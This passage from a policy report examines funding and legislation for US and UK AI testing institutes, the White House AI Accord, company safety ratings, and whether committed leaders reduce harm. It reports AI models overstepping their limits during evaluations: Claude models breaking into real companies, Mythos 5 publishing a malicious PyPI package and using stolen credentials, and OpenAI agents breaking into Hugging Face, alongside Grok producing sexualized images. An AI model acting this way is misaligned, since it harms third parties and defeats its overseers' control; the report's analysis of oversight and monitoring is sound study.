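| Appropriation plus half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Pending House bill | $20 million | 4.4 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | 3.1 |
| Withdrawn amendment to the House bill | $100 million | 0.9 |

The lower ratio makes the American center look slightly better funded than it is, because a loan, unlike an appropriation, has to be repaid. The gap may also widen soon. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years, the institute will have about £106 million a year, or $141 million. That would be 14 times the American appropriation and five times the amount the Trump administration has requested.

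The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center, but the gap in their budgets is much larger, so comparing budgets exaggerates the difference in how many people are available to test a model. The British institute presumably spends the extra money on things such as computing power and outside research.

### The administration's request for more money

The administration sidelined the center but has asked Congress to more than double its budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a plan to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The administration also wanted to cut most of NIST's other work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million, while adding 34 positions for AI.

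Officials' reasons for the increase differ from those of the center's founders. Gates and Szakal first list the global adoption of American AI and the country's dominance over foreign competitors, followed by testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats and studying advanced Chinese models. National competitiveness can evidently be an argument for safety work as well as against it, since officials who want to beat China also want to know what Chinese models can do.

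Even so, the extra money could pay for much of the same work. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is useful even if the person who ordered it cares more about national advantage than safety. But if the center spent most of its increase on testing Chinese models, it would add little to what the public knows about the American companies that lead the field.

As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have granted the increase. In November the Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

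### What H.R. 9363 would protect

Congress has funded the center but has not passed a law establishing it, so the next commerce secretary could rename it again, merge it into another office or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give it a legal basis. Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none.

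The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate money for the center each year. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized, so the center's budget could stay at $10 million even if the bill became law.

Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to authorize that amount, then withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need, while Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House procedural rule that limited the bill to $20 million, and both explanations may be true. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, so the limit doesn't reflect a disagreement between the parties.

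The center's $20 million budget would not go very far. The bill would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president, who earns a little under $300,000 a year. Fifteen experts at that rate would cost more than a fifth of the budget, before the center spent anything on computing power. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire as many experts as its work required.

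The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director of the center within three months of the bill becoming law. But the director would have no fixed term, so the bill would not have stopped the White House from removing Burns after four days, as it did in 2026.

The bill would not have guaranteed further reports either, because it says the director "may" publish evaluations as he or she thinks appropriate. Companies would have to agree before the center published any information they had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate them. These terms would encourage companies to cooperate with a center that has no power to demand access, but they would also let a director who wanted to please the White House legally publish nothing.

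The bill would have helped most by increasing the center's influence. The center's director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. In June this would have included Fall in the formal discussions about Anthropic's models, although it wouldn't have required Bessent or Wiles to take his advice.

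The bill would also make the center harder to abolish, because closing it early would take another act of Congress. That protection would last only five years. If the bill became law in December 2026, the protection would expire in December 2031, nearly three years into the next presidential term. The center would need the support of another Congress by then.

The bill has not moved since the committee vote on June 25, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), last updated no later than mid-November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills into a package that the House could vote on in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and someone will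 have to reintroduce it.

A bill with unanimous support in committee has a good chance of being reintroduced, even though control of the House is passing to the Democrats. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. But H.R. 9363 has so far shown that broad agreement isn't enough to fund an agency. Funding also requires time on the House floor, a Senate vote, the president's signature and then an appropriation.

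### The White House Accord

While the bill waited, Trump made an agreement with technology companies that needed neither a vote nor public money. On September 29, 2026, he hosted nearly two dozen technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The six were Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

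The one-page text calls on each company to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check its safety controls. Those controls should include monitoring models during training and use for signs that they are hacking into other systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the passage on hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own models had done this.

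NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The administration also hasn't explained how it will check that the companies comply.

On December 3, officials met the six companies that signed the AI accord, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by then how they will put their internal controls into practice. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, but only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance.

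Anthropic and OpenAI need to spend little extra on these steps, because both already had internal safety teams and board committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concluded that the commitments did not seem to go much further than those the leading developers had already made. The Accord could make more of a difference at a company that has done less, if its executives take the deadlines seriously.

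The Accord's most useful sentence may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei has said that companies need a narrow exemption from antitrust law before they can discuss slowing down together. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the sentence could serve as that exemption, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns. A statement signed by the president might make federal officials less likely to object to the meetings, but it can't stop private lawsuits, and private plaintiffs have already sued several of the companies over their alleged coordination.

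Trump's administration had leaned toward government testing only a few months earlier. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers could give federal agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The Accord left that system in place but gave the main job of checking models to the companies and the auditors they hire. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that this leaves the government's evaluators with an "unclear mission".

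The Biden administration had also persuaded AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments without penalties, in July and September 2023. But a few weeks later it created a public institute that could test the companies' models and publish its findings. When the six companies signed the Accord under Trump, that institute had not been allowed to publish an assessment since June. The 2026 promises are more specific than those of 2023, but the public is less likely to learn from the government whether the companies keep them.

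On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center.

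### Incidents and convictions

Trump seems to have signed the Accord more in response to events than because he had changed his mind. He had called fears about AI a "hoax", and on the day he signed it he said he would "never stifle" the technology. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, connects his new interest in safety to break-ins by OpenAI's agents, warnings from people who had left AI companies, and the approaching elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI.

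Even so, the administration's position had changed somewhat. Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside safety assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials had suspected the evaluators of wanting to slow AI down for ideological reasons. The Accord now asks every signatory to hire an outside evaluator. The administration also set its deadlines a month after the elections, which is modest evidence that the commitment wasn't only for the campaign, although AI remained a political problem for Republicans after they lost both chambers of Congress.

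Officials in both countries, however, supported public testing before the accidents of summer 2026, so their reasons did not depend on those accidents. Britain gave its institute £240 million in 2025, a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Trump administration had asked for $28 million for its center by June 2026, and Obernolte introduced his bill that month, both before the break-in. He had been arguing since at least the start of the year that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency.

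The break-in gave the center's supporters a better argument. On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency" of the center's mission, and Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources. Kratsios had already supported establishing the center in law, so the incident may have affected his sense of urgency more than his views. OpenAI also asked policymakers that summer to give the center more money and support. But by early December, none of this was known to have increased the center's appropriation.

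Britain reacted to the same incidents by promising its institute £120 million. Its government described the spending as a condition for economic growth, and argued that the benefits of AI depend on businesses and public services being able to withstand new threats. It announced the money two days after governments and companies shut down websites because of a flaw that AI helped to find in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns probably came too late to affect the amount, since officials settle most of a budget well before they announce it, but the earlier incidents may have.

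The same accidents led to public money in Britain and company promises in the United States. This is partly because a British chancellor can deliver a funding increase, while an American president has to ask Congress for one. But Trump could have let the center publish its reports again and given it a permanent director without Congress, and by November he had done neither. The accidents prompted both governments to act, but their leaders' existing views about regulation and public testing seem to have shaped what they did.

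## Whether AI companies with committed leaders are safer

Safety budgets, board committees and pauses in training are worth having only if they make AI systems less harmful. It is hard to tell whether committed leaders achieve that, partly because people often judge a company by its chief executive's speeches or its published procedures rather than by the harm its systems cause.

A leader's statements about safety can differ widely from the company's practices, and neither necessarily shows how much harm its products cause. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, while Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis reported by ETV Bharat. A company with thorough safety procedures can still have a serious accident, and a company with few users may harm few people even if it has almost no procedures.

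### An index of safety practices

The best-known comparison of company practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and answers to a company survey up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the areas the experts knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4 and an F is 0) and averaged them.

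| Company | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

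Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had published a fuller safety framework and run more tests, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks had changed after a leadership reshuffle. But its grade improved only from D to D+, so it rose partly because other companies' grades fell.

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nobody with defined authority to act on a bad result. It also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. Returning the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives reviewers less to credit, so some of xAI's fall may reflect silence and not worse practice.

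The index also gives some credit for what leaders say. One indicator is whether they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. If companies with outspoken leaders score higher, that is therefore partly a result of how the index is scored.

### What the framework ratings count

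In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at companies' written promises. They scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

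Stelling and colleagues' criteria for risk culture include "tone from the top", which in other industries means the priorities senior managers convey to their staff. The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company can earn credit with a well-written statement of its leaders' commitment. Staff surveys like Zohar's would be much better evidence. The 34% score is also out of date, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after the ratings appeared.

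Both ratings mostly measure practices rather than outcomes. Even in the index's "current harms" area, only one of the nine indicators covers a company's record of safety incidents. Four others are scores on standard tests, and the rest cover matters such as privacy, watermarks and military use. Anthropic earned the best grade in this area, although its Claude models had already broken into outside companies' systems in January and April. The reviewers could not have known about the break-ins, because Anthropic had not yet discovered them.

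Measuring practices makes sense because nobody can wait for catastrophes to find out which companies were careless. In factories, researchers could check whether a better safety climate predicted fewer injuries, but as far as is known, no one has shown that a higher score on either AI rating predicts less harm. Within the index, the overall ranking doesn't neatly match the ranking on current harms, since Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms.

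### Musk, xAI and the Grok images

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is not a clear example of an uncommitted leader. He signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that much of the industry opposed. He objects mainly to restrictions on what a chatbot may say or draw, which he tends to treat as censorship. In January 2026 CNN reported, citing an anonymous source, that he had told staff he was unhappy with the limits on the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Three members of the company's small safety team had recently announced that they were leaving.

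On December 29, 2025, Musk's social network X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok. Users could have Grok undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, according to Newswav. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualized imagery of women.

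The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher number. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that applying this share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days gives about three million sexualized images, or about 190 a minute. Almost 25,000 appeared to show children. The center is not neutral about Musk, since X sued it in 2023 over earlier research, though a judge dismissed the case. Its total is compatible with the newspaper's lower figure because it also includes images of men and children. Neither number shows how many images were illegal or made without the subject's consent.

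X said that it removed illegal material, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the authorities. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He added that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed the problem whenever someone tricked Grok. His denial doesn't contradict the center's count, because an image can sexualize a child without nudity. Blaming users is only a partial defense, since the company then changed the product, limiting the feature to paying users on January 9 and adding technical barriers to undressing people in images on January 14.

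By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok for a time. California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and the European Commission opened its own case later in January.

The episode is fairly strong evidence that leaders' attitudes can affect how much harm a product does. Using AI to undress people in photos was a well-known abuse, and xAI added safeguards 16 days after launch, so it could probably have included most of them from the start. Doing so need not have made it lose the race with its rivals. The evidence about Musk's personal role is weaker, because no public document shows him approving the feature without safeguards. The episode is also weak evidence about whether xAI would be as careless with a model that could help make a biological weapon.

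### Anthropic's break-ins

Amodei's business decisions are better evidence of his commitment than his speeches. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed choices that had cost the company business. Anthropic had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026 but didn't release one generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its biology filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise being more permissive. The critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, listed counterexamples, including Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its abandoned promise to pause.

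None of this prevented Claude from attacking real organizations. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had been trying to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

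Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It accessed several hundred rows of the company's data and kept going after recognizing the target was real. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find money for a phone number to get one before it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

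Anthropic behaved well in some respects. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search and disclosed the incidents within a week. The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet. But it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and made a similar argument in a letter to Congress that it later withdrew. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

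In September Anthropic revised its explanation. It now thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic had also found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

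These failures seem to have come from poor checking and gaps in knowledge, not from leaders refusing to fund safety. Anthropic was running the tests for safety reasons, but neither it nor Irregular had properly checked whether the machines were offline. Anthropic's pre-release checks also didn't reveal that a model might behave so badly, because nobody had thought to try a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. Committed leaders can pay for better checks, but they can't supply knowledge that the field doesn't have. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

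Staff may also share less of a leader's commitment to safety when a company grows as fast as Anthropic. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's technical staff with more understanding and responsibility than those at other companies, but thinks much of the company doesn't share that culture. This is one writer's impression from conversations, but the company's August risk report disclosed lapses that fit it, including agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company didn't have to reveal these lapses.

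### Why METR thought the risk was low

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), concerned the danger that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, a larger danger than a few break-ins. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as low, up from "very low" in February, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Anthropic argued that the models probably can't do much harm secretly, that training has probably not given them hidden and pervasive bad goals, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

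Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

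If limited ability kept the models from causing a catastrophe, a company with an indifferent chief executive and equally limited models would have been almost as unlikely to cause one. A leader's commitment would start to make a large difference only once models could do serious damage in secret. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new models may then arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

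The October review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

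### What it would take to show cause and effect

Anthropic has a more committed leader than xAI, better safety practices, and no scandal on the scale of the Grok images. The available data can't establish that its leader's commitment produced the better record.

There are too few AI companies to test reliably whether those with committed leaders cause less harm. With the nine in the index, a correlation between leaders' commitment and harm would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation were as strong as the one between safety climate and injuries in workplaces (0.39), a study of nine companies would detect it only about one time in six. A reliable test would need about 50 companies, and there aren't 50 frontier developers. Researchers could instead study teams within companies, as Zohar did in factories. They would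 need anonymous surveys of each team, repeated over several years, and a record of the incidents that each team's models caused.

Companies also differ greatly in how much they disclose. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, whereas OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Public incident databases don't solve this, because they depend on what companies and journalists reveal. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, attributes the breaches to badly configured tests. That was Anthropic's explanation at the time, but the company revised it eight days later.

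The records would be comparable if companies shared a common legal definition of an incident, had to report every one, and had auditors who could check the logs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial model, because it examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, though xAI didn't take part. Voluntary access also has limits, since Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

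The companies' products and users differ too. Grok posts its images on a public network, where anyone can sample them. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were also getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in bikinis, but those images appeared in private chats, where outsiders can't count them. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six test runs, or about one in 23,500, which can't be sensibly compared with three million pictures. To compare companies fairly, researchers would need rates for the same activity, such as harmful images per million requests to edit a photo, or unauthorized intrusions per million hours of agents' work.

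Giving every model the same test would also help, but only if the test is good. Anthropic itself has warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Uneven detection may be the most misleading problem, because a company that looks harder for break-ins finds more of them. Suppose one developer has ten break-ins in a year and detects eight, while another has forty and detects four. If both report everything they find, the safer company will look twice as dangerous. Outsiders could correct for this by hiding, say, 20 staged break-ins in each company's logs and counting how many its monitors catch. If the first company's monitors caught 16, outsiders could estimate from its eight reported break-ins that it had about ten in total. If the second company's monitors caught only two, they could estimate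 from its four reports that it had about forty.

Even with all this, a committed leader might have joined a company whose staff would have been careful anyway. The most useful evidence would come from following one company through a change of leadership while its products and reporting rules stayed roughly the same. Meta's reshuffle is a weak test because Meta was also developing new models and facing new state laws, and nobody outside the company has a count of its incidents from before the reshuffle.
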